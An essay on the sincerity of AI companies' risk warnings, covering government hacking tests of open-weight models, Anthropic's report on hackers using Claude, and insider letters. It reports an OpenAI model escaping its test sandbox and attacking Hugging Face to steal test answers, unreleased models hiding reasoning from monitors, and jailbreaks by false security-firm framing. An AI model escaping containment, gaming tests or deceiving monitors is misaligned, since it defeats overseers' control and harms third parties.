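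Amodei had partly answered this by asking governments to make evaluators compulsory, but he had not addressed who would pay them. A month later, Anthropic's draft bill confirmed Karpf's worry, since its evaluators were self-certified and paid by developers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

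### Jake Gold's challenge

On the day the September essay appeared, the software engineer Jake Gold proposed a test of Amodei's sincerity. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asked him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to release Fable's weights on the day the model launched. Gold argued that any other rule would end in capture, because the leading companies would help to write it and could best afford to comply, whereas open weights would leave them nothing to game. He did not explain why this would slow development, but companies would presumably spend much less on training a model that anybody could then sell.

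Gold called Amodei principled, citing sacrifices such as leaving OpenAI, and did not accuse him of bad faith. Gold's own business is building AI infrastructure, and it probably does well when good models are free.

The proposal would cost Anthropic a great deal, as a convincing signal should. But it fails as a test of sincerity because Amodei would reject it even if he were sincere. It would give criminals and the Chinese state the best American systems on launch day. It would also exempt models that companies keep for their own use, so a developer could still use its strongest AI to build the next one, which was the first danger in Amodei's essay.

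A better test would be whether Amodei supports a policy that costs Anthropic money but creates no danger he believes in. He could, for example, support a law under which the government chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy on developers, and let them publish their findings without the company's permission. The levy could rise with revenue, so that Anthropic paid more than its smaller rivals. Such a law would not give anyone access to a dangerous model, so he would have no safety reason to oppose it.

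## Independent tests of the risks attributed to open models

One premise of the accusation is that the evidence of danger from open-weight models is too weak to account for the companies' warnings. Researchers can check this without knowing anyone's motives. If people with nothing to gain from closed models find the same dangers, those dangers could explain the warnings without a hidden motive. Such findings would not prove that the companies are sincere, since a firm that only wanted to hurt its rivals would also use a true warning. By late 2026, government institutes and outside researchers had confirmed much of what Anthropic said about open models and hacking, but they had published far less about biological weapons.

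### What an open model adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of an open model have to show its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, and not only that it could help someone do harm. For example, a free model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if scammers already have good templates and spam filters stop most of the messages either way.

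Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the published weights add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
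6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk". They thought people disagreed partly because their studies had covered different steps in assessing risk. Their assessment supported LeCun and Ng's complaint, made a few months earlier, that the fears went beyond the evidence.

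The NTIA, too, thought the evidence was limited when it supported open weights in July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restrictions, but only "at this time". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that marginal risk would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even if officials could predict perfectly how models would perform. The agency was judging the models of 2024 and admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into later ones.

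Estimates of a new model's risk also depend on what analysts compare it with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If analysts compare each open model only with the one before it, every release may look harmless while the total risk grows.

### Tests of Chinese models in 2026

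The British and American governments both tested the leading Chinese open-weight models for hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. The easiest tasks required only a general technical background, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

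The testers also ran the models against The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. UK AISI had found open models 6 to 10 months behind closed models for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

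The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested GLM-5.2 separately. One of its tests was ExploitBench, in which a model gets a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

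The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, the day before Nvidia's open letter. On ExploitBench, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so in about 20 of 41 attempts. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

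*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with Firefox and GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai announced in August. Firefox's developers publish repairs to its code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a repair to find the flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim.

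Other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement over earlier open models. Irregular, a security firm that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

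In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other models to acquire the same hacking skills. On 29 September, it warned that such models had arrived and that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai had also advertised GLM-5.3 as a rival to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence.

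### How far behind, and what the lag means

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined several tests into an index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter lag of about four months for general ability, based on models released in early 2026.

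| Tester | Open model | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models of early 2026 | General | 4 months |

All these estimates put open models months behind closed ones, but they differ on hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking. The testers used different tasks. Closed models also improve in jumps, so a single release can change the estimated gap by months.

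Barry's figure also raises a doubt about Anthropic's comparison. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement in August is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. If Barry counted from the announcement, GLM-5.3 was probably weaker overall than Mythos Preview, though it could still have matched it in some kinds of attack.

These lags show how long only closed developers had an ability, which UK AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare, but they don't measure marginal risk. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open model with the same skills adds less risk if people have already installed fixes for those flaws.

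The testers aren't completely disinterested either. CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary was debating action against Chinese models during the same weeks. UK AISI tests closed models in partnership with their developers, and Epoch AI has accepted money from OpenAI to build a mathematics benchmark. But none of them sells access to a closed model. Officials who wanted to restrict Kimi K3 also got little support from the testers' results, which showed that it was well behind American models at hacking.

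There is much less public evidence about biological weapons than about hacking. UK AISI warned readers not to apply its findings beyond hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology but checked only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. These tests can't show whether an open model would help someone make a weapon. The published tests therefore support Amodei's warnings about hacking better than his July argument that attackers might work much faster than defenders in some fields, such as biology.

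### Refusals and missing knowledge

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how testers worded a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting round refusals, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks given without a stated harmful purpose. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, it also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI points out that such results understate how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

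Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company postponed publishing the weights to finish its safety work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training remains when someone downloads the model and runs it without the screening and monitoring.

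Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude. Anthropic was testing its own product in that comparison, and Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model three months earlier. Still, CAISI's and SaferAI's results for the previous GLM model make the high success rates against GLM-5.3 believable.

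A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of their models' training data. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject through as much as 300 million tokens of further training, which is far better than refusal training, which people can often undo easily. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in a request, so an attacker with the right documents could get round the filtering.

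Moonshot tried data removal on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company said it had left material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This made the model somewhat worse at hacking, though it remained much better than its predecessor. Hacking is probably a hard skill to remove, because a model that is very good at understanding and writing software can work out many attacks for itself. Biology knowledge may be easier to remove, since laboratory details are difficult to deduce without having read them.

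Moonshot's decision is useful evidence because the company had no reason to exaggerate the dangers of open models. It made its product worse at something customers might want, which suggests it thought the risk was real. It was also under threat of American sanctions, so it may have been trying to placate Washington. Critics raise much the same doubt about Anthropic's sacrifices. Whatever its motive, Moonshot reduced one danger and still published the weights on 4 November.

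*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how well safeguards for open models will ultimately work, or how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tests of hacking ability have narrowed the uncertainty about added risk since Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024. To remove it, researchers would need to know how often criminals succeed with an open model when a closed one would have stopped them.

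### Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers

The Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used a closed model, Anthropic's own Claude. According to Anthropic, the hackers attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers divided the attack into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. They made only a few important decisions themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery.

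LeCun dismissed the report as part of a campaign for regulation, but security specialists had more specific complaints. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had attacked them. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish its evidence for blaming China. It also didn't explain the 80% to 90% figure, whose meaning depends on whether it counted commands or hours of work. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else did. Anthropic may have been protecting the victims or an investigation, but outsiders had to rely on the account of a company with an interest in the subject.

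Events in 2026 largely resolved Tentler's doubt about what AI could do. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, and an OpenAI model had broken into a real company. This made the 2025 report more plausible, but it did not supply the evidence Beaumont had found missing. It also can't confirm who the hackers were or how much of the work Claude did.

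UK AISI's tests also give a rough idea of what was possible in 2025. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in November, completed roughly a third of The Last Ones, about as much as GLM-5.2. Models of that period could therefore do a lot of an attacker's work but would often have needed human help. This is closer to Anthropic's description, in which people made the important decisions, than to headlines about hacking without people.

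The hackers could have avoided Anthropic's monitoring by running an open model on their own machines, but it would have been less capable than Claude. In tests that CAISI published in late 2025, DeepSeek V3.1, a leading open model at the time of the attack, scored 36.7 on a benchmark of known software flaws, while Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7. A year later, the gap in ability between open and closed models was much smaller.

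### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a closed OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate. Willison (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails switched off. The model escaped from the isolated system that was supposed to contain it and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

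Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to The Stack, the team then used GLM-5.2, running on the company's own computers, to go through more than 17,000 logs of the attackers' activity. Running the model there also meant the team didn't have to send sensitive records and stolen passwords to another company.

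Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. It also gave the signatories of the July letter a concrete example of open models helping defenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cited it as evidence against the assumption that American AI is good for US security and Chinese AI is bad for it. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in praising open models, just as Anthropic has in warning about them. But Hugging Face gave a specific account of what its team did, which required admitting an embarrassing security failure.

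The incident is a stronger argument against banning open models than against testing them. Hugging Face needed a model only to read logs, so a version with less hacking skill might have worked as well. Developers of closed models could also offer security teams versions that refuse less, but a company would need to be approved before an attack happened and would still have to send its records to the developer. Regulators would find it hard to separate the danger from the benefit by looking at refusals alone. CAISI counted GLM-5.2's willingness to help with exploits as a weakness, but a model that refused anything resembling an attack would have been useless to Hugging Face.

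## Judging the motives of researchers who speak in public

Outsiders can test an open-weight model, but they can't test the unreleased systems inside Anthropic or OpenAI, or yet test predictions about AI in 2030. On these subjects lawmakers rely on what researchers tell them, and most of those researchers have something to gain from being believed. Philosophers have worked out when such an interest should count against a speaker, and medical researchers have measured how much difference it makes in their field.

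### When a speaker's interest matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dreamed of a snake biting its own tail. A dream isn't evidence about chemistry, but other chemists' experiments confirmed that the structure was right. Similarly, a company's wish to be rid of open models doesn't make those models safe.

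The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), held that attacking the speaker is sometimes reasonable. If the audience is relying on someone's word, evidence of bias is a good reason to rely on it less, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. When the audience can check an argument for itself, the speaker's interest has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. People who dismiss every warning from an AI company as marketing are doing what Walton described as "poisoning the well", which is calling someone so biased that nothing they say could count.

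The companies' warnings about open-weight models are the easiest to check, because anyone can download the models and repeat the tests. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 before Anthropic warned about it. But outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for what Claude did in the Chinese hacking campaign. Anthropic's commercial interest therefore matters less when it warns about open models, which are the warnings LeCun objects to most, than when it describes its own systems. It still matters somewhat, since a company can publish only the true results that suit it.

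In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, and the layperson knows nothing else about them, Goldman would trust the other. This rule seldom helps in the AI dispute because both sides usually have money at stake.

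Goldman also shows why counting experts can mislead. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to believe in a danger if it is real as if it is not. Learning that she believes in it should double the odds that it is real. If a second, equally reliable researcher reached the same view from separate evidence, the odds would double again. But if he is 80% likely to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, his agreement adds nothing. Similarly, when many people work at the same company and read the same essays, agreement beyond the first few may add little evidence.

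Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Some predictions about AI were for dates that have already passed.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published Andreas Lundh and colleagues' review of research on industry sponsorship. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of independent studies had favourable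 results, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

Sponsored trials did not look worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. The bias probably came in elsewhere, in ways that don't require anyone to invent data, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one or not publishing failures. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results.

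The pattern continues in newer research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of trials with mixed funding. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work.

Sponsorship doesn't always exaggerate a product's benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies that industry had not funded. A company deciding whether to fund expensive human trials needs to know whether the drug works. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the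 28 others.

Nobody can apply the figure of 1.27 to AI, because medicine has thousands of similar trials and it is usually obvious which result the sponsor wants. An AI company that reports a danger might win rules against its rivals, or it might lose customers and have its best model taken off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. How much to adjust for the company's interests, and in which direction, therefore depends on the particular warning. The medical evidence does show that honest people following good procedures can produce results that favour whoever is paying.

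### Lies, convenient beliefs and hiring

Self-interest can affect what a company's researchers say in several ways. One is lying, though a lie about catastrophic danger would be hard to keep up among thousands of employees, many of whom leave to join competitors. Internal messages or former staff would probably expose it.

A more common problem is that people come to believe what suits them. A researcher whose shares are worth millions may find it easy to accept that her company should stay ahead because its rivals are careless. Her private messages would match her speeches, so leaks would not expose the bias. The best evidence of it would be a change of opinion after she acquired the shares.

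Hiring can also make researchers' opinions match their employer's position without changing anyone's mind. People who fear AI apply to Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 after disagreements that included safety. People who believe in open research have had reason to prefer Meta. These employees may have held their opinions before they were hired, so evidence of long-held belief rules out lying and convenient changes of mind but not this kind of selection. Correcting for it requires asking researchers outside the companies for their views.

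### What surveys of researchers found

The newest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked researchers for probabilities and defends its methods in its *FAQ*.

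| Survey | People | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | 272 | Expert panel | 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks; 23.5% chose centralised power |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2026 | Over 4,000 | 4% | 3.4% named existential risk when asked what worried them most |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% chance of human extinction or similar |
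| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |

The London survey's results seem to contradict those of the AI Impacts surveys because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6% of 3,718 answers. Alignment and control made up 4.0%, and hype 5.1%. Few AI researchers, then, are preoccupied with the catastrophes that company heads describe, although many think them possible.

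Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey as possibly biased towards alarm, because people who fear AI may be keener to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large such an effect could be. In that study, people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a question based on one in the 2023 survey. The survey's respondents had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

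AI Impacts has a good answer to this criticism. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, paid those who replied, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed activists did not produce that figure. The 85% who did not reply could still hold different views. AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough guesses and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

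Both surveys also compared researchers in industry with those in universities. Karanam found that about 3% of each group named existential risk, and AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both. If working in industry made researchers more fearful, there should have been a gap between the groups. But "industry" includes many firms that don't sell frontier models, so the comparison can't rule out an effect among the much smaller number who work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

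### Opinions from before the money

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI as those surveyed seven years later. In 2016, OpenAI was a new nonprofit with nothing to sell and Anthropic did not exist, so the companies did not invent the fear to protect their products.

Some of the executives' views also predate their commercial stakes. In February 2015 Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. That May he emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI project. He wrote that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first, and that the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

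These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman took up safety and regulation in 2023 to protect ChatGPT. The email is weaker evidence than the blog posts, because he was trying to recruit a rich man known to fear AI. It also contains an early version of the defensive argument for racing, which was then about Google and later about China. Altman's company has since opposed or softened several safety rules. If money changed his position, it made him less keen on regulation, which fits the deregulation reading better than the competition reading.

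In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, emailed Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman after reading an essay which argued that published research could help an unscrupulous group with enough computers build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. OpenAI did not set up a profit-making arm until 2019.

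Sutskever therefore had a safety argument for secrecy before OpenAI had customers. But he also wrote that openness was useful in the meantime for recruitment, which suggests that the founders already thought about openness partly in terms of advantage. By 2023 he was saying competition was the more important reason to keep models closed. OpenAI released the email in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a strong incentive to choose messages that helped its case.

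### Resignations

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He gave up a prestigious job, and his warnings cast doubt on the value of his life's work. But he was 75, already rich from selling a company to Google, and said his age was another reason to leave. He also said Google had behaved responsibly, so resentment is an unlikely motive. His departure is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he gave up less than someone in mid-career would have.

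Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI let him keep the shares. He later became well known for the forecast *AI 2027*, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

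His case also shows why a lack of complaints from former employees means little. OpenAI's agreements gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet about anything that made the company look bad, including carelessness about safety. Public warnings from former staff are also biased in the other direction, because people who leave because they think the fears are overblown have less reason to say so publicly.

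More insiders spoke out in 2026. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described a wave of warnings and departures that February, including a researcher who left Anthropic partly to write poetry. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had signed an employees' letter in July while working at Anthropic, wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Such accusations damage the companies' reputations, so they are probably not part of a corporate plan. They fit the idea that the companies hire sincere believers who then find their employers too reckless. A resignation can show how strongly someone holds a belief, but people also give up careers for beliefs that turn out to be wrong.

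### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or mention open-weight models.

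A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the list had 1,324 names, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An estimate in Mowshowitz's post, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the share of employees who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high because it counts signers from other parts of Google.

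Anthropic's share could be higher because it attracts people who fear AI, or because its staff had more to gain from a slowdown. The names from Meta help a little to separate these explanations. Meta publishes its models' weights and was behind the leaders, so its employees had less to gain from a scheme that might freeze every company's position.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their employees were therefore not rebelling by signing, and they risked very little. The 267 people who signed anonymously may still have expected some negative consequences, and they gained no publicity.

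*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement's wording as careful and slightly vague, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. The Decoder also notes that the signers disagree with one another. Some of their comments are more revealing than the statement. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building smarter-than-human AI without international rules "insane and suicidal".

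A company drafting talking points would not have written all of these comments. Still, the agreement of more than a thousand signers is weaker evidence than that many independent opinions would be, because they work in the same few buildings, read the same research, and had all just learned that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. By Goldman's reasoning, the comments that describe first-hand experience count for more than the number of names. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that Claude was doing more of his team's work every month and had made the team much faster. Outsiders can't check that directly, but he is in a position to know.

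### What staff told a reporter

The most serious private fears to become public came from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models.

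These reports are strong evidence against the theory that staff repeat warnings they don't believe. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and no company would want its staff to say that to a journalist. Anthropic had just gone public, so many of these employees presumably owned shares whose value depended on future releases.

The sources spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge their expertise or their grievances. Frightened people are also more likely than others to call a reporter. One remedy insiders were debating was to keep the best models for internal use. That might suit the companies too, because nobody could distil a model that was never on sale. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

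The insiders also disagree about their leaders. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Two months earlier, a Fortune (2026) report on a resignation from Anthropic had quoted the opposite claim, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be true if senior researchers are more worried than the executives who run the business. An executive's speech would then be a poor guide to what the company's best-informed people think, and might understate their fears.

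### Three speakers and the same questions

Amodei runs a company that develops closed models, LeCun founded an open-source AI company, and Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who won the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton. Asking the same five questions about Amodei, LeCun and Bengio makes it harder to excuse an ally for something one would criticize in an opponent.

Others can check several of Amodei's predictions because he gave dates for them. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic disclosed that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. He was right about the direction but expected the change too soon. In 2023 he told the Senate that within two to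 three years AI might supply the missing steps for a large biological attack. That period has passed, and public tests have not settled whether he was right.

LeCun's best-known prediction failed. In 2022 he said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were soon able to answer such questions, although he can reply that they had learned how people describe the world rather than how it works. His dismissal of Anthropic's hacking report as part of a campaign of "dubious studies" looks less justified after the 2026 tests. Bengio has made fewer short-term predictions. In 2023 he expected superhuman AI within roughly 5 to 20 years, and it is too early to judge that prediction. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose sources other researchers can look up.

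**What does the speaker gain?** Amodei has the most money at stake, because he co-founded Anthropic, which has revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the motive of personal greed but not the desire for Anthropic to win. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised €1 billion in a single day, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). It is building an alternative to language models, so he profits if investors believe that today's leading systems are a dead end and that openness is safe. Bengio sells no models, but in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that designs safer AI with about $30 million from donors, several of whom worry about AI catastrophe. His interest is much smaller than the other two men's, but his warnings still serve it.

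Researchers' earlier statements can help in judging their motives. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while he worked at Google and five years before he founded Anthropic. That paper dealt mainly with accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows a long-standing interest in safety but not his present fear of catastrophe. LeCun signed a 2007 article calling for open-source software in machine learning, six years before he joined Facebook. So neither man took up his cause to suit his employer. Bengio changed his mind. He had paid little attention to catastrophic risk until ChatGPT appeared, and he has described how painful it was to think that his life's work might do harm. His new view is unlikely to be wishful thinking, because it makes his own achievements look worse.

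**What did the speaker stand to lose?** LeCun risked nothing when he made his charge of regulatory capture in 2023, because it suited Meta's strategy. He was more persuasive in June 2026, when he condemned the American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as "mediaeval". He was defending foreigners' access to the products of a company he had accused, even though a French startup like his might well have gained from the restrictions. Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic far more than any of his essays did. Bengio, as a tenured professor, risked mostly friendships and reputation.

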